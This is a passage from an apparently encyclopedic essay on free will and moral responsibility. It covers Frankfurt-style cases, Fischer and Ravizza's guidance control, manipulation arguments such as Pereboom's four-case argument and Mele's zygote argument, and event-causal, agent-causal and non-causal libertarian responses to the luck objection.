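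Graham goes further, arguing that Lewis's reply is decisive and that, without a good argument for incompatibilism, it is no less reasonable to believe compatibilism. That underrates the difficulty the argument creates for compatibilists. *No Easy Compatibilism* argues that denying the fixity of the past and denying the fixity of the laws both have theoretical drawbacks, which is partly why newer theories, such as Christian List's, try to avoid doing either. Van Inwagen describes his own aim as identifying these drawbacks, and he doesn't expect to settle the matter, since philosophers hardly ever refute one another. We can now say fairly exactly what a compatibilist must accept to keep the ability to do otherwise. She has to say that Maria was able to do something that she would have done only if the past or the laws of nature had been different, and that this is no more mysterious than a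 glass that could break but never does.

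## Free will as being the source of one's actions

A compatibilist can avoid the dispute about the past and the laws by denying that Maria had to be able to keep her hand down to be morally responsible for her vote. Until the late 1960s, both sides usually took for granted that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt named this the "principle of alternate possibilities" and argued that it is false. If he was right, Maria might deserve blame for her vote even if the Consequence Argument is sound.

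### The device that never switches on

Suppose that Maria is a juror and a neurosurgeon called Black wants the defendant convicted. While removing a tumour from Maria's brain, Black secretly leaves a device there that monitors her thinking. If she is about to decide to acquit, the device will make her decide and vote to convict. It never has to intervene, because Maria weighs the evidence and decides by herself that the defendant is guilty. She could not have voted any other way, yet she seems exactly as responsible as she would have been without it.

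Frankfurt's own example involved Black and a man named Jones. The tumour comes from a version John Martin Fischer published in 1982, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020). How Black would interfere doesn't matter. Frankfurt invited anyone with a theory of "could have done otherwise" to give Black whatever means would take that ability away, such as a threat, a potion or direct control of the nerves. A machine or unguided natural forces could also take Black's place.

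Maria's inability to vote otherwise does not explain why she voted as she did. Without the device, she would have voted the same way for the same reasons. Frankfurt argued that if a fact has no bearing on why someone acted, there is no reason to give it any weight in deciding whether she is to blame.

Frankfurt thought that the principle of alternate possibilities gets much of its appeal from cases of coercion. Suppose three men have each decided to do something, and then someone threatens them with a terrible penalty unless they do it. One is so stubborn that he ignores the threat. Another panics, forgets his decision and acts from terror alone. The third would have given in to the threat, but he acts on the decision he had already made. Only the man who panicked has an excuse, although the third man couldn't have resisted the threat either. So coercion excuses people when it explains what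 they did, not simply because it leaves them no alternative. Frankfurt proposed instead that a person is not responsible for what she did if she did it *only because* she could not have done otherwise.

Because Frankfurt's replacement principle includes the word "only", Maria can be responsible even if determinism is true, as long as she also raised her hand because she really wanted to. Without that word, an incompatibilist could say that she is not responsible because determinism would mean she acted from causes that left her no alternative. But Frankfurt said he would describe the principle without arguing for it, so his example doesn't by itself establish compatibilism, as Fischer pointed out in *Responsibility and Control* (1982). Black's device plays no part in causing Maria's vote, but in a deterministic world earlier causes do produce it. An incompatibilist can therefore agree that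 responsibility doesn't require alternatives and still hold that determinism would rule out responsibility.

### Did Maria have an alternative after all?

Some defenders of the old principle reply that Maria had a small alternative. She could have failed to vote guilty *on her own*, in which case the device would have made her do it. Fischer calls alternatives like this "flickers of freedom" and doubts that they are robust enough to matter. If the device had switched on, the vote would have been something that happened to Maria, not something she did. It is hard to see how the possibility of Black controlling her could make her responsible when she votes on her own.

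Robert Kane in 1985 and David Widerker in 1995 raised a more damaging objection about how the device could step in at the right time. The device seems to need an earlier sign of what Maria will decide. Frankfurt suggested a twitch in the face that always comes before one decision and never before the other. Suppose Maria's face would twitch if she were about to decide to acquit, but it doesn't. Does this guarantee that she will decide to convict?

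If something settled her decision before she made it, an incompatibilist has no reason to agree that she is responsible. If nothing did, she could still have decided to acquit after the device's chance to intervene had passed, so she could have done otherwise. Either way, the example doesn't show someone who is clearly responsible and clearly has no alternative.

Fischer accepts that the sign guarantees the decision, and even that Maria might not be responsible. But he argues that if she isn't responsible, the device can't be the reason, because it never affected her. The device is enough to remove her alternatives, so lacking alternatives doesn't by itself remove responsibility.

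Others try to build an example in which nothing guarantees the decision. In one by Derk Pereboom, Joe is considering whether to claim an illegal tax deduction, and he could decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurred to him first. Nothing determines whether such a reason will occur to him, and even if one did, he might still cheat. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make him cheat as soon as it sensed the moral reason. No such reason occurs to Joe, and he cheats. He could not have decided against cheating, because the moral reason he needed would have set off the device.

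Alfred Mele and David Robb give an example without the sign. Black starts a process in the person's brain that will produce the decision Black wants at a particular moment, unless the person makes that decision on his own at that moment. David Hunt imagines that every neural pathway to the other decision is blocked, although the person's deliberation never runs into the blockage. Critics answer that having only one open pathway differs little from having the decision determined by the state of the brain.

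The examples have become so intricate that people's intuitions about them may not count for much. Fischer's reply to the dilemma is more convincing because it relies only on the claim that an idle device can't excuse anyone. But an incompatibilist can accept that claim and still object to the way determinism would remove alternatives, by producing the action itself. Kadri Vihvelin, a compatibilist who defends the dispositional account of ability, argues in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that Frankfurt's strategy is a bad way to defend compatibilism. On her view, an idle device doesn't take away Maria's ability to vote the other way.

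### What makes an action one's own

If responsibility doesn't depend on having alternatives, it presumably depends on how the action came about. Most compatibilists concede that determinism would prevent Maria from being the *ultimate* source of her vote. They deny that responsibility requires this, and try to explain a more modest sense in which an action can come from the person who performs it.

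Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that whether an action is a person's own depends on how their desires relate to each other. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as raise one's hand, and a second-order desire is a desire about other desires. Suppose Maria wants to vote guilty because she finds the evidence convincing, and she wants this desire to move her. Her desires then match, or "mesh", and the vote is her own. Now suppose she votes guilty because she wants to get home in time for dinner, but wishes she weren't the sort of juror who could be moved by such a desire. Her vote then comes from a desire she doesn't identify with.

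On this account, a person can act freely without being able to do otherwise. Frankfurt described a drug user whose addiction is irresistible but who doesn't mind being addicted, and he held that this willing addict is responsible for taking the drug. Martin Luther is supposed to have said "Here I stand. I can do no other" when he refused to recant, and people admire him for it. Even if his conscience left him no choice, he fully endorsed it. Someone who thinks responsibility requires alternatives can reply that Luther's earlier free choices formed his conscience, so his responsibility traces back to a time when he could have done otherwise. Compatibilists who think determinism rules out alternatives at every time can't give that reply, so they have to say that the endorsement itself is enough for responsibility.

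Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are only more desires. If Maria's wish to get home can be alien to her, her wish not to have that wish could presumably be alien to her too, and it is unclear why the higher desire should count as what she really wants. Frankfurt's account also does not address whether Maria would have noticed if the evidence had been bad.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory centres on responsiveness to reasons. They distinguish *regulative control*, which includes the power to do something else, from *guidance control*, which doesn't. In their example, a learner driver called Sally steers a dual-control car to the right. Her instructor lets her, but he would have forced the car to the right if she had tried to go anywhere else. Sally has guidance control of the car because she steers it herself, but she lacks regulative control because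 she couldn't have made it go anywhere else.

Guidance control requires that the process that produces the action, which Fischer and Ravizza call the "mechanism", respond to reasons and be the agent's own. To test whether Maria's mechanism responds to reasons, we keep her ordinary way of deliberating fixed and vary the reasons. The mechanism responds to reasons if she would have recognised a reason to acquit had a witness confirmed the alibi, and would have acted on such a reason in at least one situation of this kind. It doesn't matter whether she could have brought that situation about, or whether Black's device would have stopped her, because the device isn't part of the mechanism that actually produced her vote. A juror with a compulsion to convict everyone would fail the test.

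A mechanism is a person's own if she has taken responsibility for it, even if she didn't create it. Normally this happens as she grows up and comes to see that her choices have effects and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them. Neither requirement conflicts with determinism, since a deterministic process can produce a different result when the evidence is different. The weak point is that Fischer and Ravizza need a way to decide what counts as part of the mechanism we hold fixed. If we hold fixed every detail of Maria's brain and surroundings, including the evidence, the result can never vary.

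### Responsible but unable to do otherwise

Fischer built *semicompatibilism* on this theory. It is the view that moral responsibility is compatible with determinism whether or not the ability to do otherwise is. Fischer is sympathetic to the incompatibilist's case about alternatives, which he thinks threatens regulative control, but he holds that responsibility requires only guidance control. So he can tell someone convinced by the Consequence Argument that if determinism is true, Maria may well have been unable to keep her hand down, but she is still to blame.

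Whether semicompatibilism is a compatibilist view depends on what "free will" means. If the term means the ability to do otherwise, as it does for van Inwagen, semicompatibilists take no position on whether free will is compatible with determinism. If it means the control that responsibility requires, as it does for many recent writers, semicompatibilism is a form of compatibilism. A philosopher can therefore consistently be an incompatibilist about the ability to do otherwise and a compatibilist about responsibility.

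Semicompatibilists have difficulty answering Maria if she asks what she should have done instead. Widerker calls this the "What-should-he-have-done defense". Blaming her for voting guilty seems to imply that she ought not to have done so, and a principle often associated with Kant is that nobody ought to do what she cannot do. Together, these claims imply that she is blameworthy only if she could have refrained. A semicompatibilist has to reject one of them, and so accept either that Maria can be blameworthy although it is false that she ought to have acted differently, or that people sometimes have obligations they cannot meet. Neither view is absurd, but most people would find either one surprising. The argument doesn't extend to praise, since a praiseworthy person did what she ought to have done.

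Van Inwagen also offers the *direct argument*, which doesn't rely on the principle of alternate possibilities. Its premises are that nobody is responsible for the remote past and the laws of nature, and that if nobody is responsible for something, nobody is responsible for its inevitable consequences. So if determinism is true, nobody is responsible for anything. To support the rule about consequences, van Inwagen imagines that John is bitten by a cobra. If nobody is responsible for the bite or for the fact that it will kill him, nobody is responsible for his death. Michael McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, objects that dying of a snakebite isn't something John does, so the example doesn't show whether the rule holds for consequences that come about through a person's own deliberation. McKenna argues that incompatibilists need neutral examples in which someone deliberates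 normally and yet clearly isn't responsible because of what came before. Cases of manipulation might provide them.

### From a puppet to an ordinary person

In 1963 Richard Taylor imagined a physiologist who has wired a man to an instrument with buttons. One button makes the man will to raise his hand, and the hand goes up because nothing holds it down. Another makes him squeeze a trigger. The man does what he wills without obstacle, so he acts freely by the standard of Hobbes and Hume, but Taylor thought he was a puppet.

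The theories of Frankfurt and of Fischer and Ravizza require more than this, but a subtler manipulator can arrange that too. Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, describes a student, Beth, whose professor wants her to give up her hobbies. The professor has neuroscientists secretly alter her so that she cares more about her studies. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned, but she weighs the reasons on each side and stays at home. The neuroscientists could also have given her a second-order desire to be moved by such reasons.

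Pereboom's *four-case argument*, which he first published in 1995, uses examples like this against compatibilism in general. Professor Plum kills Ms. White for selfish reasons. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, lists four conditions that Plum meets throughout, each of which some compatibilist has offered as sufficient for acting freely:

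- Nothing constrains him, and the act flows from his character.
- His second-order desires match the desire he acts on.
- His reasoning would respond to different reasons.
- He can grasp moral reasons and regulate his behaviour by them.

Only the origin of his reasoning changes from case to case.

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states by remote control. Just before he starts to think about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly self-interested, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. He would not have killed her otherwise.
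2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, though not always. Thirty years later, this leads him to kill White. Nobody has interfered with him since.
3. Plum had an ordinary birth, but his family and community trained him so rigorously that he acquired the same habits of reasoning, with the same result.
4. Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. The past and the laws of nature, working through his genes and upbringing, lead him to reason selfishly and kill White.

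Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between neighbouring cases could explain why Plum would be responsible in one but not the other, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. In Pereboom's view, the best explanation of all four verdicts is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision. If so, Maria isn't responsible for her vote in a deterministic world. Pereboom means the kind of responsibility that involves *basic desert*, which is deserving blame or praise simply for what one did.

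Mele's *zygote argument* (2006) reaches the same conclusion in one step. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Because she knows the complete state of the universe and all its laws, she can work out how to create a zygote in Mary that will grow into Ernie, a man who will perform the action that brings the event about. She does so, and Ernie grows up, deliberates and acts. Mele's argument is that Ernie isn't free or responsible, and that he doesn't differ in any relevant way from anyone else in a deterministic universe, since other people's zygotes also resulted from causes that made their later actions inevitable.

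The zygote argument is harder to resist in one respect, because no one touches Ernie's brain after his conception, so he can't claim that anyone interfered with his thinking. But for the same reason, it is less obvious that he isn't responsible for his actions. Cova argues in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* (2022) that very few people share the intuition on which the argument depends.

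### Looking for a difference

Nearly every manipulation argument has two premises, as De Marco and Cyr (2024) explain in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. The first is that the victim of manipulation isn't responsible, and the second is that the victim doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic world. McKenna calls rejecting the second premise a "soft-line" reply and rejecting the first a "hard-line" reply.

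The obvious difference between Case 1 and Case 4 is that someone else planned what Plum would do in Case 1. An incompatibilist can respond with cases that have no planner. Pereboom replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by chance. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a gentle woman until a freak electromagnetic storm passes over her house one night. She wakes with a killer's values, deliberates according to them and murders her neighbour. If she isn't responsible, the absence of a manipulator isn't enough to make someone responsible.

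Another suggested difference is that manipulation singles out its victim, whereas determinism applies to everyone. In *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*, Moore (2024) answers by imagining billions of manipulators, each assigned to a different person. It would be odd if Plum became responsible for killing White because everyone else had a manipulator too.

A more promising difference is how people come by their values. Mele compares Chuck, who enjoys killing and who worked freely for years to rid himself of his qualms about cruelty, with "Sweet Sally", one of the kindest people alive. While Sally sleeps, psychologists erase her values and install Chuck's. She wakes wanting to kill a neighbour, finds to her surprise that the desire fits everything she cares about, and kills him that afternoon. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible and Sally isn't, although both now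 act on the same values. *Bypassing* views explain this by saying that the psychologists went around Sally's capacity to assess, endorse and sustain her own values, as *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own can explain the judgement in a similar way, since Sally never took responsibility for the mechanism that the psychologists installed.

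The bypassing view gives a natural verdict on Sally and can be extended to Plum in Case 1. But Plum in Case 2 developed his capacities over thirty years, and so did Ernie. A bypassing theorist has to say that they are responsible, which is a hard-line reply. Many compatibilists combine soft-line and hard-line replies, but the soft line only postpones the uncomfortable verdict because, as McKenna puts it, "a crafty incompatibilist can simply alter her manipulation case".

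Buckareff offers a new soft-line reply that applies only to Case 1. He argues that Plum doesn't kill White freely in that case because he doesn't exercise intentional agency at all. The argument starts from a standard problem in the theory of action. Donald Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the man on the other end of his rope. This desire so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the man falls. The climber's desire caused the result he wanted, but he didn't let go intentionally, because the desire caused it in the wrong way. Christopher Peacocke described a neurophysiologist who reads a person's intentions and then decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. This person's body, too, moves as he intends, but only because someone else chose to move it.

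Buckareff argues that Case 1 has the same structure. On his account, making up one's mind is an extended action that begins with an intention to settle what to do and ends with a decision. The neuroscientists' intention to make Plum a murderer intervenes between the two, so the decision isn't Plum's own doing. In ordinary determinism, no second agent's intention comes between them, so the argument can't move from Case 1 to Case 4.

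Buckareff's reply has two weaknesses. In Pereboom's original Case 1, the neuroscientists could control Plum from moment to moment, and critics complained that this left him with no agency. Pereboom revised the case so that they press the button once, before Plum begins to reason. Unlike Peacocke's neurophysiologist, they don't carry out an intention on Plum's behalf, and what happens after the button press looks much like ordinary deliberation. The second weakness is that Buckareff extends his diagnosis to devices on the ground that a device carries out its designer's intentions by proxy. That can't be true in Pereboom's example of a machine that has no designer. Even if the reply succeeds, an incompatibilist could start the argument from Case 2 or from Ernie's case. Buckareff leaves those cases to other writers, some of whom argue that Ernie is in effect carrying out Diana's plan.

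### Accepting that the victim is responsible

Hard-liners conclude from the similarity between the cases that the manipulated person is responsible after all. Frankfurt held that if a manipulator gives someone a new character, that person is responsible for the choices it leads to. He argued that we are all products of circumstances we didn't control, and that it doesn't matter whether those circumstances were natural forces or another person's designs.

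McKenna's version is more cautious. He begins with Case 4, where Plum is an ordinary man who can feel remorse and weigh moral reasons, and who had a normal upbringing. Someone who hasn't already made up her mind about determinism has no decisive reason to deny that this man is responsible, so she should suspend judgment. If, as Pereboom says, no relevant difference separates any case from the next, she should also suspend judgment about Case 3, then Case 2, then Case 1. McKenna claims only a stalemate, not to have shown that Plum is responsible. He thinks this is enough because the incompatibilist set out to prove something.

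Ordinary cases give the hard line some support. New parents and religious converts sometimes find that their values have changed radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, and we still hold them responsible for what they do afterward. But their cases are less extreme than Sally's, because a convert usually keeps some old values by which to judge the new ones, while Sally has lost hers.

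Kane called this "a hard line indeed", and Moore gives an example that shows why. Jenni, a young actress, is deliberating about whether to sleep with a casting agent in exchange for a part. He grows impatient and spikes her drink with a pill that slightly strengthens her desperation for the job, and she agrees. At that moment she may satisfy every compatibilist condition, but it is very hard to say that she freely consented. A hard-liner could answer, correctly, that the casting agent has wronged her terribly whether or not she acted freely, but the pill still seems to have made her consent worthless.

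Hard-liners often try to make their view more attractive by asking us to look at the decision from Plum's perspective, where we see his reasons instead of the button. Moore objects that this perspective can be an illusion. If a scientist stimulated Plum's brain so that he seemed to be walking on a beach, we would trust the facts about the laboratory over his experience. But the comparison is imperfect, because there is no beach, whereas Plum does have a desire to kill White and does reason from it. He is wrong about where the desire came from, and compatibilists deny that its origin settles whether he is responsible.

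Moore's other argument starts with a scientist who moves only Plum's arm, so that it shoots White against Plum's will. Everyone agrees that Plum isn't responsible. The scientist then intervenes one step earlier in the chain of causes, then another, until he is acting on the brain processes behind Plum's desires. If no single step back makes Plum responsible, he isn't responsible at the end either. A compatibilist will say that a step does make a difference once the chain runs through Plum's own assessment of his reasons, because only then do his thoughts affect what he does. This reply still has the uncomfortable implication that a scientist can make Plum guilty of murder by intervening slightly earlier.

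Some compatibilists say that the victim is responsible, but less so. McKenna has suggested that a person like Sally is fully responsible for her act but not for the character behind it, so she is responsible for fewer things than Chuck. Others hold that she is less blameworthy for the act itself. Patrick Todd argues that this concession undermines compatibilism. If Ernie is even slightly less blameworthy because of how he came to exist, and he doesn't differ relevantly from anyone else in a deterministic world, then determinism would make everyone less blameworthy, which Todd thinks compatibilists can't accept. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reply that they can, because compatibilism is the claim that people could be responsible in a deterministic world, not that they would be as responsible as we now suppose.

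### Is determinism what does the damage?

Manipulation arguments are meant to show that determinism threatens responsibility, so it matters whether a manipulated person would seem any more responsible if determinism were false. In an example that De Marco and Cyr adapt from Mele, manipulators treat a woman named Paru much as they treated Sally, but the past and the laws of nature leave open whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or pass out. She kills the first neighbour. She meets standard libertarian conditions for free action, but she doesn't seem responsible. In *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*, Cyr uses similar cases to argue that manipulation is a problem for libertarians too. They can't just blame Plum's lack of responsibility on his manipulators, because they think Maria isn't responsible either, and she has no manipulators. If they say instead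 that Plum isn't the source of his act, they need an account of being the source that excludes Plum and Maria in a deterministic world but doesn't exclude people whose acts are undetermined. Compatibilists will object that such an account assumes what the argument was meant to prove.

In *Aborting the zygote argument*, Kearns (2011) extends his criticism of Mele's argument to manipulation arguments in general. If the manipulation itself removes the victim's responsibility, then victims differ from ordinary people and the argument fails. If it doesn't, the manipulation is unnecessary, and we should be able to describe people in deterministic worlds who plainly lack responsibility although nobody has manipulated them. When Kearns describes such people, the intuition that they lack responsibility disappears.

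Pereboom can reply that we should expect this, because the causes of ordinary actions are hidden from us and the neuroscientists are in the example to make such causes visible. But the neuroscientists may distract us as easily as they inform us, because they bring in a hostile purpose as well as a cause. Case 2 and Ernie's case also involve designers, and intuitions are much less firm about Natalie's storm or a machine that nobody built. The manipulation argument therefore loses force as other people's control over the victim is removed and only the past and the laws of nature remain.

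Someone who still thinks that none of these people is responsible doesn't have to blame determinism. Pereboom himself concludes that most kinds of indeterminism would not give people the control that basic desert requires. Mickelson (2019), in *Free Will, Self-Creation, and the Paradox of Moral Luck*, suggests that the problem is *constitutive luck*, the fact that nobody chooses the make-up from which her choices begin. This would be true of Maria whether or not the laws are deterministic.

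## Whether indeterminism would help

If the Consequence Argument is sound, Maria could have kept her hand down only if determinism is false. But indeterminism might not be enough, because an undetermined vote might not be under her control either. Hume argued in 1739 that if nothing about a person determines what she does, the action has too little connection with her to make her responsible for it. Philosophers now call this the luck objection. Van Inwagen calls it the "*Mind* argument" because several versions of it appeared in the journal *Mind*.

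### Rewinding the vote

In *The Powers of Rational Beings* (2009), van Inwagen describes Jane, who is about to either confess a lie or stay silent. An electrical pulse is heading towards a fork in a pathway in her brain. If it goes left she will confess, and if it goes right she won't, and neither the laws of nature nor the state of her brain settles which way it will go. Jane can't steer the pulse, because if something she did made it go left, its direction would be determined. Van Inwagen finds it plausible that the outcome of a process is up to someone only if she can make that outcome inevitable. If so, the outcome of an undetermined process is never up to anyone.

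In a 2000 paper, van Inwagen put the same worry as a thought experiment. Alice told the truth when she might have lied. God rewinds the universe to shortly before she spoke, much as James imagined for his walk home, but does so a thousand times. In the passage that Peped reproduces, Alice told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times, counting the original occasion. Van Inwagen thinks that anyone watching would become convinced that the outcome of the next replay was a matter of chance.

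Now suppose that Maria had a 70 per cent chance of voting guilty just before she made up her mind. If we replayed that moment ten thousand times, with the same memories, values and testimony each time, she would raise her hand in about 7,000 replays. The rest of the argument applies to Maria the steps that Speaks (2009) sets out in *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories*. When we are about to watch replay number 5,087, it is surely random whether she will raise her hand. If it is random then, it was also random on the original occasion, because later replays can't have made it so. So her actual vote was random, and she did not cast it freely.

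Laura Ekstrom, a libertarian, objected in 2003 that arguments of this kind shift between two meanings of "chance". If "chance" means having had a probability below 1, Maria's vote was a matter of chance, but it begs the question to assume that such a vote can't be free. If it means happening without intention or purpose, chance does rule out freedom, but Maria voted intentionally and for a purpose.

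Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, answers by restating the problem without the word. In his example, Clara can accept a bet by turning a key on a machine that uses quantum events to light either a red lamp or a white one. Everyone agrees that it isn't up to her which lamp lights. Scientists have also hidden a device in her head that, when it works, scrambles her brain signals as she deliberates, so that she is exactly as likely to turn the key as not. It works only half the time, but when it fails, her own deliberation happens to leave her with the same even chance. Shabo challenges libertarians to explain how her choice when the device fails differs, in a way that matters to free will, from a randomised outcome. He argues that even if her own reasons set the odds, that doesn't settle whether the outcome was up to her *given* those odds.

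Pruss (2022) argues that the replays are not evidence against the agent's control, because not every possible result can count against it. He argues that the same choice every time would count against it, and that a series that never settled into a stable proportion would be neutral at best. The steady mixture that van Inwagen imagines must therefore be neutral or even count in favour. That seems right about the statistics, but the replays also raise a problem that doesn't depend on them. The runs are exactly alike until Maria decides, so nothing about her beforehand explains why she voted guilty in one run and not in another. A libertarian theory has to find something else that makes the difference due to her.

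### Undetermined events within deliberation

*Event-causal* libertarians start from a compatibilist's account of acting for reasons and add that a person's reasons must cause her action without making it inevitable. In one version, which Alfred Mele developed without committing himself to it, the chance comes during deliberation, before the person reaches a judgement. Suppose it is undetermined whether Maria will remember that the alibi witness hesitated. If she remembers, she judges the defendant guilty, and her judgement determines her vote. The replays look harmless, because she votes differently only when different considerations have come to mind. She also loses little control, since even if determinism is true, nobody controls which memories surface.

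This version gives incompatibilists too little. It isn't up to Maria whether the memory comes or whether it leads to a guilty vote. The kind of rule the Consequence Argument relies on then implies that the vote isn't up to her either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* therefore questions whether someone who accepts such decisions as free still has a good reason to be an incompatibilist.

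Robert Kane puts the chance in the decision itself. He holds that Maria can be ultimately responsible for a vote that her character made inevitable, provided that some of the choices that formed her character were undetermined and were hers. These choices, which he calls "self-forming actions", occur when a person is torn. Suppose Maria has doubts and believes she ought to keep arguing with the other jurors, but she also wants to vote guilty and get home for dinner. She makes an effort of will to resist the temptation. The strength of this effort is indeterminate, as a particle's position can be, so it is undetermined whether the effort will succeed.

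One of Kane's replies to the replay test is that two runs could not be exactly alike, since "exactly the same" has no meaning for efforts of indeterminate strength. Mele and Ishtiyaque Haji answer that the objection works just as well if the runs are as alike as they can be. Kane also points out that indeterminism doesn't always excuse. If a man tries to shatter a glass tabletop, and it is undetermined whether his blow will be hard enough, he may still be responsible for the damage when the glass breaks, because he did what he was trying to do.

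The tabletop example covers only the cases in which Maria resists temptation, so Kane later proposed that a torn person makes two efforts at once, one towards each choice. Whichever choice Maria makes, she succeeds at something she was trying to do. Critics doubt that it is rational to try to make two obviously incompatible choices at the same time. They also note that the man is to blame for breaking the tabletop only because he swung at it freely, so Maria's efforts would have to be free too, and Kane needs to explain how they could be.

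Kane's answer is that earlier free choices shaped the character behind the efforts. This can't be true of a person's first free choices, which Mele, who gives a similar account, places in early childhood. In Mele's example, a small boy decides not to snatch his sister's toy, although until that moment there was a chance that he would. Mele finds it implausible that the boy deserves no credit at all, and slight responsibility of this kind could build up over a lifetime. But the replay test doesn't measure how much responsibility someone has. If the difference between two runs is luck for an adult, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also be luck for a child. Fiorello's (2025) doctoral thesis expands Kane's self-forming actions into a further answer to the luck objection and adds a narrative account of personal identity.

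Mark Balaguer's theory is simpler. His character Ralph has equally strong reasons for moving to New York and for staying in Mayberry. Balaguer calls this a "torn decision", and he thinks Ralph is in control of it because nothing else settles it. Ralph chooses consciously and on purpose. We should expect someone who is really choosing each time to choose New York in some replays and Mayberry in others.

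Derk Pereboom thinks this account gives Ralph no role in settling his decision. In *Free Will* he calls this the *disappearing agent* argument. On an event-causal theory, only events cause anything, and the relevant events are the agent's desires, beliefs and efforts. If these are evenly balanced, they leave the decision open, and since nothing else has any causal role, nothing about the agent settles which decision occurs. Christopher Franklin and others reply that reasons can account for a decision without guaranteeing it. When Maria votes guilty, her wish to get home raises the probability of that vote and helps cause it. In the runs where she holds out, her doubts do the same for that choice. This does explain why each choice is intelligible. But both sets of reasons are present in both runs, so it is much less clear that they explain why she votes guilty *rather than* holding out.

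Event-causal libertarians also have to say what indeterminism adds. Suppose Maria votes for the same reasons in a deterministic world as in an indeterministic one. Kane, Franklin and Ekstrom answer that only the undetermined Maria could have exercised her control in either of two ways. If the Consequence Argument is sound, indeterminism gives her an opportunity she would otherwise lack, but no extra means of determining which way things go.

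### Causation by the agent

Timothy O'Connor, who defends an *agent-causal* theory, says that Maria herself supplies what the events leave out. On the usual view, causes are events. If a car splashes a pedestrian, the cause is strictly the car's driving through a puddle, not the car. Agent-causal libertarians hold that the cause of a free decision is instead a person, who persists through time, and that no list of events involving her could replace her as the cause. On O'Connor's account, Maria's decision consists in her causing herself to have an intention to vote guilty, and no earlier event determines that she does so.

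Van Inwagen argues that this doesn't help with the replays. In Speaks's reconstruction, Alice herself causes one of two brain events, one of which guarantees that she will lie and the other that she will tell the truth. When God rewinds the universe, she causes the first in some runs and the second in others. Which one she will cause in replay 5,087 seems as random as before.

An agent-causal theorist has a better answer to this than Kane does. If causing a decision in this way just *is* exercising free will, then the runs differ in how Alice exercises her free will, and it is wrong to call the difference mere luck. Kane can't say this, because on his theory the agent does no causing beyond what the events do. But the answer depends on the claim that agent causation amounts to control, which critics challenge by asking whether it was up to Jane that she became the cause of her decision to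 speak. The standard reply is that she caused that too, and caused her causing of it, and so on without end. Van Inwagen says that he doesn't understand how a thing, as opposed to a change in a thing, could cause a change, so for him agent causation explains "a mystery by a mystery". He adds that some notions that sound like nonsense, such as curved space, turn out to make sense.

Another problem is that if Maria alone causes her intention, her belief that the defendant is guilty doesn't cause it, so it is unclear how she votes *because of* that belief. O'Connor answers that she does so if she already had the relevant desire and the intention she causes is an intention to satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that no other explanation works this way. Dry brush explains why lightning started a fire because the dryness helped cause the fire, not because of some feature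 of the fire. Randolph Clarke avoided the problem by proposing that a person and her reasons both cause her free decision, and that the reasons make the decision more or less probable without determining it.

Some recent philosophers make agent causation less peculiar by arguing that all causation is fundamentally causation by things. Water dissolves sugar, just as people make decisions. But then an electron can also be an undetermined cause of what it does, and few people think electrons have free will. The difference between Maria and an electron would have to be that she acts for purposes, as compatibilists have said all along.

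### Free actions without causes

Carl Ginet thinks that the luck objection succeeds against any theory on which earlier events cause free actions without determining them. On such a theory, he says, it would be a matter of chance whether Maria raised her hand. He concludes that a free action has no cause at all. He thinks raising her hand is Maria's action partly because of how it feels, since an action has an "actish" quality that a twitch lacks. It seems to her *as if* she is directly making it happen, although Ginet denies that she literally causes it.

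This removes the dice, but the replays still come out differently, and Ginet says even less than O'Connor about what Maria does to make them differ. A feeling is a poor candidate, because Ginet himself allows that someone could produce an event with the actish quality by stimulating a person's brain, and such an event would hardly be an exercise of control. Hugh McCann, who defends a similar theory, says that an action is active in a way that nothing more basic explains. That might be true, but critics would have to accept the very thing they doubt.

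Reasons are hard to account for here too. Ginet describes a woman who wants to get her glasses from a friend's room and also wants to wake the friend, who is asleep there. On Ginet's theory, she goes in for the glasses if, as she enters, she remembers wanting them and intends her entering to satisfy that desire, and has no such intention about waking him. But suppose her desire for the glasses did not help cause her to enter, and her desire to wake him did. Many philosophers would then say she is mistaken about why she went in.

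Uncaused actions are also probably rare. Justin Capes argues that everyday behaviour shows the usual signs of causation. For example, Tony buys a chocolate cake when his wife asks him to. He wouldn't have bought it if she hadn't asked, and he would have bought a carrot cake if she had asked for that. Maria's vote depends on the testimony in much the same way. If only uncaused actions can be free, her vote probably wasn't free, whether or not determinism is true.

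### The claim that free will requires determinism

Some compatibilists think libertarians fail to rescue free will because they remove the determination it needs. The classic statement is *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It* (Hobart, 1934), published in *Mind* by the American philosopher Dickinson Miller under the pen name R. E. Hobart. He didn't claim that determinism is true without exception, only that any exceptions would take freedom away.

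Hobart's main argument is that praise and blame attribute acts to a person's character. If Maria reproaches herself for a hasty vote, thinking "How careless of me!", she attributes the vote to a fault in her character, which makes sense only if the vote came from her character. An undetermined vote, Hobart argued, would express nothing about her. It would be as if a "freakish demon" had thrown the decision into her mind, or as if her legs had suddenly carried her somewhere she didn't want to go. He concluded that libertarians defend moral judgement with a doctrine that would make it meaningless.

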